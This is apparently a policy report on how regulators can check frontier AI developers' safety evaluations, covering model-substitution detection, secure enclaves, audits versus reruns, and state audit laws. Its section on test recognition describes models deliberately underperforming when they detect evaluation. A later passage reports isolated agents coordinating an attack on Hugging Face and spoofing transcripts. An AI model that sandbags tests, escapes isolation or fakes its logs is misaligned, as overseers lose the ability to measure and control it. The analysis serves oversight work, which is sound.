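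A regulator that can't inspect the servers can compare outputs. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how surprising each response would be if the claimed model had written it. Changing the claimed model's settings tends to make the whole batch of responses more or less surprising together, while a substitute model produces individual responses that remain improbable at any temperature. On 26 honest services running two open models, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. When a provider sent a tenth of its requests to a different model, the method had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 test conditions.

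Those results are good for a method that gets only text from the provider, but they wouldn't justify an accusation. At the highest false-alarm rate, a regulator that tested an honest provider every month would have a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The method also requires the claimed model's own probabilities, which the regulator could get for a closed model only with the developer's help.

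*AgentProv* (2026) instead identifies a model by which tool it picks when several would do the same job. It correctly told the models apart in all 630 pairs it compared. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that AgentProv compares the service with only one reference configuration of the claimed model, so an honest provider that changes its system prompt or sampling settings might appear to have substituted another model. A provider that does substitute a model may be harder to catch, because checks based only on outputs often hold up poorly against realistic substitution methods, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

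Unannounced sampling reduces the provider's opportunity to cheat. The regulator opens ordinary accounts and sends the same harmless questions, at unpredictable times, to the public service and to the special connection it was given for testing. If the answers differ consistently, the provider may be running two models. But sampling covers only the times and services the regulator tries, so morning requests would miss a weaker model the provider uses only on busy evenings. Sampling also can't reach a model the provider uses only internally.

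The Commission can require the provider to turn off logging during tests, which also makes it harder for the provider to prepare for the regulator's questions. But this doesn't prove which model answered them, and the provider still knows that requests arriving through the special connection come from the regulator. Turning off logging can even mean losing useful evidence, because the logs might have shown which copy of the model handled each request. The regulator should at least keep its own record of every request and response.

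In the invented evaluation, the developer deliberately tested a copy from two weeks before release, without refusal training. Comparing its outputs with the released model's would only confirm that the two differ, which is already known. The AI Office would need hashes of both and the training records for the two weeks between them. It could then run the 200 tasks on the old copy and on a version of the released model without safeguards. If the old copy scored 40 percent and the newer version scored 52 percent, the developer's figure would be accurate for the copy it tested but out of date for the released model.

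Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state which model version and safety settings their conclusions depend on, and that a conclusion lapse or be reviewed when these change materially.

### Testing without handing over weights or questions

Someone may steal a model's weights if the developer shares them with an evaluator. The developer may also train, deliberately or by accident, on any test questions the evaluator shares, which would spoil the test.

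One answer is to test on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which "clean teams" study the other company's secrets in isolated rooms and stay out of business decisions that those secrets could influence. The checker could run the cyber tasks on one of the developer's monitored computers without the weights leaving the building. However, the developer controls the machines, so it could read the checker's questions or load a different model. On-site testing is therefore better suited to a rerun, in which the developer already knows the questions, than to a regulator's own evaluation.

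A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can keep both sides' secrets. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, and the chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe how an evaluation would work:

1. The chip signs a hash of the software in the enclave.
2. The developer and the evaluator each compare this with the hash they expect, to make sure that nobody has added a program that copies their files.
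3. They upload their code to the enclave, along with the weights and the questions, which travel through encrypted connections.
4. They review and approve each other's code before anything runs. If one side hides part of its code, software can confirm that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

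In the first trial, in 2024, Anthropic, the UK institute and the non-profit OpenMined tested GPT-2, a small and very old model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

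*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets. Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models. AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works, used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

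The pilot showed that companies will trust an enclave with real secrets, at least on a small scale. AVERI's test used a single Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models need many. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. Trask and colleagues don't report the model's scores, the number of prompts or the cost. They put the extra computing at under 5 percent, a figure that comes from Nvidia, not the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

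The evaluators still had to trust Google. Some of its code was proprietary, so they couldn't inspect everything, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google also supplied the model, the cloud computers and the service that signed and verified the evidence about the enclave's software. That arrangement is reasonable for preventing a benchmark from accidentally entering training data, but a regulator that suspected a company of cheating would want someone other than that company to run the cloud and the verification.

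Even a perfect enclave can run the wrong model, because the developer chooses which weights to load. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting the enclave's signed results in a public register and letting users verify that the model they are using is the one that passed. The prototype used Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, so it shows that the method is feasible but not that a developer of closed models would accept it.

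The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data in a closed environment. The programme's first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so for now it has little bearing on tests of dangerous abilities.

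A cryptographic proof of a score would require less trust in chips and cloud companies. The developer first commits to its weights, in effect by publishing a hash of them. It then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm, without seeing the weights, that they produced those answers. In the basic version, the developer must still see the questions to run them. The proof also can't show that the prompts drew out the model's full ability, or that the public service uses the same weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, and Charnock and colleagues think such tools will probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

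### Models that recognise a test

A checker with full access to the right model can still get a misleading score, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In a 2025 case mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception in Apollo Research's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might partly explain them. The low rates could still be genuine, since a model can notice that an exercise looks artificial and behave as it normally would. Tests of ability can have the same problem, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably detect deliberate underperformance by o3.

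A rerun may repeat the misleading behaviour. Suppose the model in the cyber evaluation recognises the practice computers as a test and deliberately fails 40 tasks it could solve, so it scores 40 percent instead of 60. The regulator obtains the same copy, checks its hash, runs the same tasks with the same harness and gets 40 percent again, with matching results on each task. The regulator now has good evidence that the developer reported its score accurately, but neither test has revealed that the model's real ability is at the threshold for extra safeguards.

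Secret questions don't solve this, because an enclave hides them from the developer but not from the model. A regulator has a better chance if it runs its own evaluation with tasks closer to real use, or monitors the model after release. If the model breaks into far more real networks than practice ones, the regulator has a reason to ask for deeper access. According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods have been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour and possible deliberate underperformance in open models.

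### Weighing security and workload against rigour

Outsiders who can see token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, which are trade secrets. A dishonest evaluator could use a copy of the model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack. The weights are the most valuable target. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars and notes that theft is also a national security concern.

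Longer and deeper tests also take up developers' time. Staff have to set up and supervise the access, and a release may have to wait. The model might also change so much during 20 business days that the evaluators test a version the company never releases.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these problems with measures from other industries, such as appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation. They add that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits of more access may outweigh the drawbacks. This second argument is fairly weak, because companies have mostly volunteered for access they were comfortable giving.

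A better argument for allowing reruns is that most of them, including a rerun of the cyber evaluation, don't need the riskiest kinds of access. The regulator sends requests to an old copy of the model on the developer's own machines, using tasks the developer already has. The developer mainly has to keep that copy and its harness working.

Better access would also benefit developers, because evaluators with more time can repeat failed tests and correct their mistakes, which makes them less likely to overestimate how dangerous a model is. A developer that offers only a public account protects its secrets, but nobody outside the company can confirm its 40 percent figure, even if it is correct.

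## Auditing an evaluation process compared with rerunning the evaluation

An audit can find problems that a rerun would only repeat, but most of its evidence comes from the company's own staff and files.

### An audit of the invented cyber evaluation

Suppose an auditor examines the evaluation in which the model scored 40 percent, below the developer's threshold of 60. She and the developer first agree on criteria, because she needs a standard to judge the test against. The criteria might require that engineers keep improving the prompts until the score levels off, and that the developer set its threshold before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should choose their own methods, since a developer that chose them could steer the audit away from weaknesses in its evaluation.

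Next the auditor finds out who wrote the tasks, which program graded the attempts, who copied the score into the report and who approved the release. She interviews these people separately and compares their accounts. If an engineer mentions that her manager asked for "the clean run", the auditor knows to look for other runs.

She then traces the published figure back to the raw logs. The 40 percent should match a file recording 400 successes in 1,000 attempts, with a transcript for each attempt. She can check a random sample of these, and the closer the score is to the threshold, the larger the sample must be. The true score could reach the 60 percent threshold only if at least 200 of the 600 recorded failures were really successes. In that case, a sample of eight failures would include at least one error about 96 percent of the time. If the developer had reported 57 percent, 30 errors would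 be enough to reach the threshold, and she would need to check about 40 failures to be equally confident. She would probably check more anyway, because even a few errors could point to a fault in the grading program.

An auditor who starts from the published figure can't find runs that aren't in the report. To find those, she has to start from the company's computing records and check them against the report. If the published run had 1,000 attempts and each took an hour, it used 1,000 machine-hours. If the records showed 3,000, she would be able to trace the extra hours to the two missing runs, which scored 47 and 52 percent. Financial auditors make the same distinction when they check both that the sales in the accounts took place and that the accounts include every sale.

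The auditor also tests the developer's internal controls, the rules and safeguards that should prevent or catch mistakes. For example, if the developer requires a second team to approve any change to the threshold, she can check whether the approvals came before the results. She can also try to alter a score in a copy of the database from an ordinary engineer's account. If that works, she has less reason to trust any score in the original, even if she finds no sign that anyone has changed one.

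Finally, she gives an opinion that the developer met the criteria, met them with exceptions or failed to meet them. If she couldn't see enough evidence, she should decline to give an opinion. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditing standards allow. In this example, she would probably report that the logs support the 40 percent figure, but that omitting two higher scores made the developer's account misleading.

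### How much confidence an audit justifies

The opinion should also state how sure the auditor is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the audit could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions through an API, reasoning traces, a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
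| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper model access, samples of testing logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
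| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor could run their own cyber tests and still largely take the developer's word that it ran its own evaluation only once. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's evaluations to check that it ran them as described. This is also the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch a company choosing its most favourable results. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

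These levels are a proposal, and no experiment seems to have tested whether an AAL-2 audit catches selective reporting more often. Even an accurate audit can mislead if its scope is too narrow. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the released model is well controlled while the company runs a more dangerous one internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

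### Illinois' yearly audit

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an audit. Its Act requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which covers the developer's safety framework, its transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Without comparing the 40 percent score with the logs, the auditor would have little basis for concluding that the developer had described its model's risks truthfully.

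Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count. It also sets no waiting period for people who move between the auditor and the developer, and a developer can hire the same auditor every year.

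The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The unredacted transparency report might contain little more than the score, but "reasonably necessary" materials should also include the logs and transcripts behind it. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Those restrictions would slow a check of hundreds of transcripts, but the auditor could still do it on the company's computers.

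The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and any recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out
- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the method and the nature of the information reviewed
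- the lead auditor's signature

The description of the method may be the most useful part for outsiders, because it should show whether the auditor opened the raw logs or only read the company's policies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and "transmit a copy of the redacted report to the Agency and the Attorney General". The state therefore receives the redacted report automatically. Law firms disagree about this, probably because the next paragraph also requires the developer to give officials access to the report on request. That paragraph allows the same redactions, so it adds little.

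Officials therefore receive the redacted report without asking, but the Act gives them no right to the full one, which the developer keeps. The Act exempts any full reports and auditors' working papers that the state obtains from public-records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected that officials might sometimes get them another way, for example by subpoena.

No clause requires the auditor to rerun an evaluation. She must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which could come to include reruns if they became normal practice. For now, generally accepted auditing standards in the US come from financial auditing. They cover how to gather evidence but not how long engineers should spend improving prompts. It is unclear whether the "materials" she can see include the model itself. She could rerun the cyber evaluation if the developer cooperated, but she might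 not be able to insist on it.

If a federal law, regulation or guidance document has equivalent requirements for both incident reporting and independent audits, Illinois can let developers comply with that instead of the state's audit requirement.

### Auditors that developers can choose to hire

California took a different approach in two laws that its governor signed in September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations". These are auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable measurements and methods. Developers don't have to hire one, and the law gives them only a modest incentive to do so, because an audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but doesn't decide the case.

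Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI models, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own metrics and methods. Every year, a verification organisation must report on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding, but not on what it found at any company.

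The other law regulates auditors more strictly. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register. Auditors can't assess systems they helped build, and they can't negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. An audit firm also can't assign someone to audit work they were responsible for as an employee of the company being audited in the previous 12 months.

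Under AB 1405, an audit report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access. If the developer of the cyber model refused to show the auditor its computing records, the auditor would have to report the refusal. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of these independence and reporting rules. California's frontier law doesn't require an audit either, so AB 1405 mostly sets standards for audits that frontier developers don't have to buy.

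At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, Citizen Portal reported. The Chamber's representative warned that a registry without clear standards would create distrust. Brundage and colleagues agree that no sufficiently detailed, generally accepted criteria exist yet. The lack of criteria is a good reason not to treat a registration number as proof of quality, but a weaker reason to delay the registry, because rules on conflicts of interest and record-keeping are useful even before people agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability.

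Proposals in Virginia and the draft Great American AI Act in Congress also include independent verification organisations. Specialised private bodies can revise their methods faster than a legislature can revise a law, but developers may pick the verifier with the easiest standard, especially if passing an audit protects them in court. In California, the main defence against this will be the agency's criteria and its willingness to suspend verifiers that don't meet them.

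The White House accord of September 2026 is even weaker. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that six companies signed voluntarily. They promise to work with an outside "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. A company could apparently keep this promise by hiring someone to test its models, without letting anyone examine how it runs its own evaluations. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board.

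### What each method can find

The table compares the two methods on five possible failures in the cyber evaluation. Rerunning here means an exact rerun with the developer's own tasks, harness and prompts.

| Failure | Audit | Exact rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer invented the 40 percent score | Finds that the logs don't support it, unless someone forged them | Exposes it, unless the invented score happens to be close to the real one |
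| The developer left out runs that scored 47 and 52 percent | Can find them through computing records | Gets about 40 percent again |
| The engineers stopped improving the prompts too early | Shows that the score was still rising, but not how high it would have gone | Repeats the same weak prompts |
| Twenty tasks are faulty | Finds the faults if a qualified person reads the tasks | Repeats the faults |
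| The score is right, but a threshold of 60 percent is too high | Can examine how the developer chose the threshold | Can't test the choice |

The audit does better on most of these failures, but the table understates the value of a rerun. A rerun gives the checker evidence not written by the company's staff. Once the model is running, the checker can also repair the faulty tasks or try better prompts, which turns the rerun into a new evaluation.

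OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, shows that rerunning a flawed test can repeat its flaws. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the company reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems. The most common flaw was a grading test that required the solution to be written in one particular way and rejected other correct solutions.

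That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 percent. A 65th run wouldn't have shown whether the model or the test was at fault, but the engineers used the repeated failures in earlier runs to choose which problems to check. The 59.4 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to the problems that o3 usually solved.

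OpenAI had a commercial reason to find these faults, because they lowered its models' scores on a test of useful skills. A developer has less reason to look for similar faults in a test of dangerous abilities. Expert review can also miss a lot. OpenAI had encouraged others to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

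Examining records can reveal what AI agents did and why, as it did in the investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the program scoring their hacking test worked.

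A success rate would have revealed none of this. A rerun might not have either, because the agents couldn't have organised the attack together if OpenAI had properly isolated them. Rerunning the test under the original conditions could have put Hugging Face at risk again.

The investigation also showed that records can be faked. The noze summary reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An auditor who traces a score to its logs therefore has to find out who could write to those logs, including whether the model could. Auditors also depend on what the company lets them publish, although Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

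METR wants future investigations to go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would examine, for example, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. Training records would help answer the first question, but the second needs new experiments on the model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

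### Lessons from car tests and bank stress tests

Car regulation combines manufacturers' own tests with official reruns. Under federal rules (40 CFR 86.1835-01), a manufacturer tests its vehicles, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may order it to submit any of them for confirmatory testing. The agency's result then replaces the manufacturer's. The EPA repeats about 15 to 20 percent of manufacturers' fuel economy tests.

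The Volkswagen emissions fraud showed the limits of this system. The EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015 describes software in the company's diesel cars that recognised an official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the software weakened the pollution controls, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the permitted level. The cars would have passed a repeat of the standard laboratory test. An audit of the test records would probably have missed the fraud too, because the measurements were genuine.

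Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. The road test didn't reveal the cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted to the software only after the EPA and California's regulator made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The case supports asking how a product works after an unusual test result, backed by the power to keep the product off the market.

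AI regulators would find the system for testing car emissions hard to copy. The law sets the emissions limit and specifies how to drive the car during the test, but no law sets the prompts, tools or passing score for the cyber evaluation. Regulators can buy a car that will stay much the same for years, whereas a developer may change its AI model within weeks or never sell it. A carmaker needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a new car model, but neither the EU nor the three US states require official approval before a developer releases an AI model. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, whereas a language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

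Bank stress tests fall between auditing a record and repeating a test. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments in reports called FR Y-14, and the Fed runs the data through its own models. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. If a bank's data are too poor to use, the Fed can assume the portfolio would suffer unusually high losses, so a bank gains little by supplying bad records.

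An AI regulator could do something similar by collecting all 1,000 transcripts and grading them with its own program. In a test of dangerous abilities, it could also count any missing transcript as a success for the model, which would give developers a strong reason to keep their files. If the developer lost 250 transcripts of failed attempts, the score would rise from 40 to 65 percent, above the threshold for extra safeguards.

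This approach is weaker for AI because a transcript depends on how the developer ran the test. The regulator can't learn from it what the model would have done with better prompts or 500 commands per attempt. The Fed can apply any hypothetical recession to the same loan data, since a bank's loans exist whether or not anyone tests them. The Fed's models also draw on long records of loan losses, while AI regulators have no comparable history of catastrophes from which to calculate a safe score.

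Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, partly because it hadn't published its full models for comment. In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing them. Disclosure helps banks spot mistakes in the models, but it could also let them adjust their portfolios to suit the models. AI regulators could reduce this risk by publishing their methods and keeping the test questions secret.

### Who pays the auditors, and who can do the work

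The Illinois law and both California laws allow the company to pay its auditor. Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 has no such ban, but it requires auditors to be independent and treats only "reasonable compensation" as not compromising that independence in itself. Banning result-based fees prevents a bonus for a good report, but an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is critical. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and want the industry to move towards other ways of paying auditors, which they would require for audits at AAL-3.

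A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself, but it suggests that occasional reruns can make auditors report more honestly.

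Illinois could adopt a similar system fairly easily. The Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, so lawmakers could add auditors' fees to that charge and let the state assign the auditors. Developers might object that a randomly chosen auditor wouldn't know their systems. The state could address this by choosing only from auditors with the necessary technical skills and appointing each one for a fixed term of several years.

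A simpler safeguard is to limit how much an auditor earns from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. But an AI specialist with six clients paying equal fees would receive about 17 percent from each, so the limit might have to be higher or the auditor would need work outside frontier AI.

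The second objection is that too few people can do these audits. Many experts recently worked for the leading developers or own shares in them, so strict independence rules would exclude some of the people who best understand the evaluations. But Illinois requires audits only of large frontier developers, and there are probably a dozen or so at most. The shortage is therefore a better argument for starting with a few thorough audits than for having none.

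Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms team up with specialist testing organisations. A developer's recent employees could work on a narrow technical question, with full disclosure, but not lead the audit. The lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole report. In the cyber evaluation, an accounting firm could compare the published score with the logs and computing records while a hacking specialist examined the 200 tasks. The accountants might struggle to judge the specialist's work, so they should ask a second specialist to recheck a sample of the tasks before they sign the report.

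## Staff, expertise and money for checking

A legal right to rerun an evaluation is of little use to a regulator without staff who can do the work. Skilled staff are usually the largest cost, and most bodies that supervise frontier AI have few or none.

### What one rerun costs

Suppose a regulator reruns the invented cyber evaluation, with its 200 tasks and 1,000 attempts, and the developer hands over the original harness. Engineers have to make the harness work outside the company, though it may depend on the developer's internal tools. A cyber specialist has to judge whether each failure came from the model's limits or from a fault in the practice computer. Reading the transcripts can take longer than running the evaluation. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 transcripts would take one person working full time more than six weeks.

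The computing cost depends mostly on how long each attempt may last. The UK's AI Security Institute allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt at its simulated network attack, and normally makes ten attempts. Developers charge different prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes, so assume an average of $5 per million tokens. The test would then cost at most

10 attempts × 100 million tokens × $5 per million tokens = $5,000.

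The 1,000 attempts in the cyber evaluation would cost up to $12,500 at the institute's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and up to $500,000 at a limit of 100 million. The actual cost could be several times higher or lower, because token prices vary a lot between models and developers often discount repeated text.

The US think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. A rerun might need three engineers and a cyber specialist for six weeks each, a lawyer for four weeks to settle the terms of access, and a statistician for two weeks. At that rate, the 30 person-weeks would cost about $202,000. These staffing numbers are guesses. Based on them, computing at the lower token limit would cost about 6 percent as much as staff, close to the 8 percent in IFP's budget model.

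Secure facilities are harder to price. The regulator needs an isolated network, because a model that is good at hacking may attack real systems during the test, as happened to the UK institute. If the regulator holds a copy of the weights, it also needs guarded computers. Working on the developer's premises avoids much of this expense, but the developer then controls the machines.

A second rerun with the same harness would be much cheaper, since the engineers would already have it working. IFP expects similar savings with a government's own tests, which can be reused for years once built. Its model allows $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field.

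### The AI Office's staff and advisers

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The total of 140 is a poor measure of the office's ability to check evaluations, because the European Commission lists six units in the office, and some of them work on subjects such as robotics and health.

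The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, apparently from 2025, reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have taken the total to about 160. In November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

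In July 2026 the EU announced that it had added 38 staff to the AI Office, according to Financial Express, which cites the Associated Press. But Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from about the same time, reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. The 38 and the 40 may be the same posts, in which case most of the new staff haven't arrived yet.

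The office also has a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. The European Commission gives him a role in model testing and evaluation. Applications for the post apparently closed in December 2024, so it took well over a year to fill.

The scientific panel adds expertise but not much labour. The European Commission's call for the panel's 60 members required scientific, technical or "socio-technical" expertise. Members serve as individuals and don't represent their employers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk. If all 60 members gave the Commission ten days a year, they would contribute 600 days, which is less than three full-time employees would work. They are probably more useful for choosing tests and judging results than for fixing the software that runs the tests.

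The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, helps with methods. The centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work with the AI Office on how evaluations can give meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers. According to the European Commission, nine of the paper's authors came from the AI Office and two from the centre, and they wrote in a personal capacity. The centre doesn't appear to have announced a rerun of any developer's safety evaluation.

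### Contracts for outside evaluation work

The AI Office buys much of its technical help. In 2025 it offered contracts worth €9,080,000 in total, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025). *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post, lists the values of the first four lots.

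| Lot | Subject | Value | Lead contractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Not publicly confirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not publicly confirmed |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Not publicly confirmed; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €2.28 million together with lot 6 (by subtraction) | Technopolis Group |
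| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing agents | See lot 5 | Not publicly confirmed |

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as the other members of the first consortium, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. Their work lasts three years, so the lot provides about €600,000 a year for six organisations, which would pay for roughly two full-time technical staff at IFP's rate. SecureBio will adapt its existing tests for the Commission, write new ones and measure how well human experts do on them (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO until the end of 2028.

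The contracts mainly prepare the European Commission to run its own evaluations. In its tender notice, the Commission asks for tests private to it, standard procedures for assessing risk, and regular briefings. It also asks for "ad hoc and on demand services for complex evaluations", such as red-teaming. These services might include rerunning a developer's test, but the notice doesn't mention reruns. Lot 6 could help most with reruns, because it would give the Commission working infrastructure for testing agents.

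### How other bodies compare

The UK's AI Security Institute has by far the most resources of the bodies below, including priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It still pays for outside help. Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for external evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records another contract for a testing partner.

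The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. IFP puts the center's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year federal loan.

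| Body | Date of information | Staff | Budget | Source of funds | Can it run a frontier evaluation today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | June 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | National government | Yes |
| US center | November 2026 | Not public | $10 million a year | Congress, plus the loan in 2025 and 2026 | Yes, but it has stopped publishing results |
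| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | December 2026 | Not public | Not public | Apparently fees on large developers, at least in part | No sign of it; its law takes effect in January 2027 |
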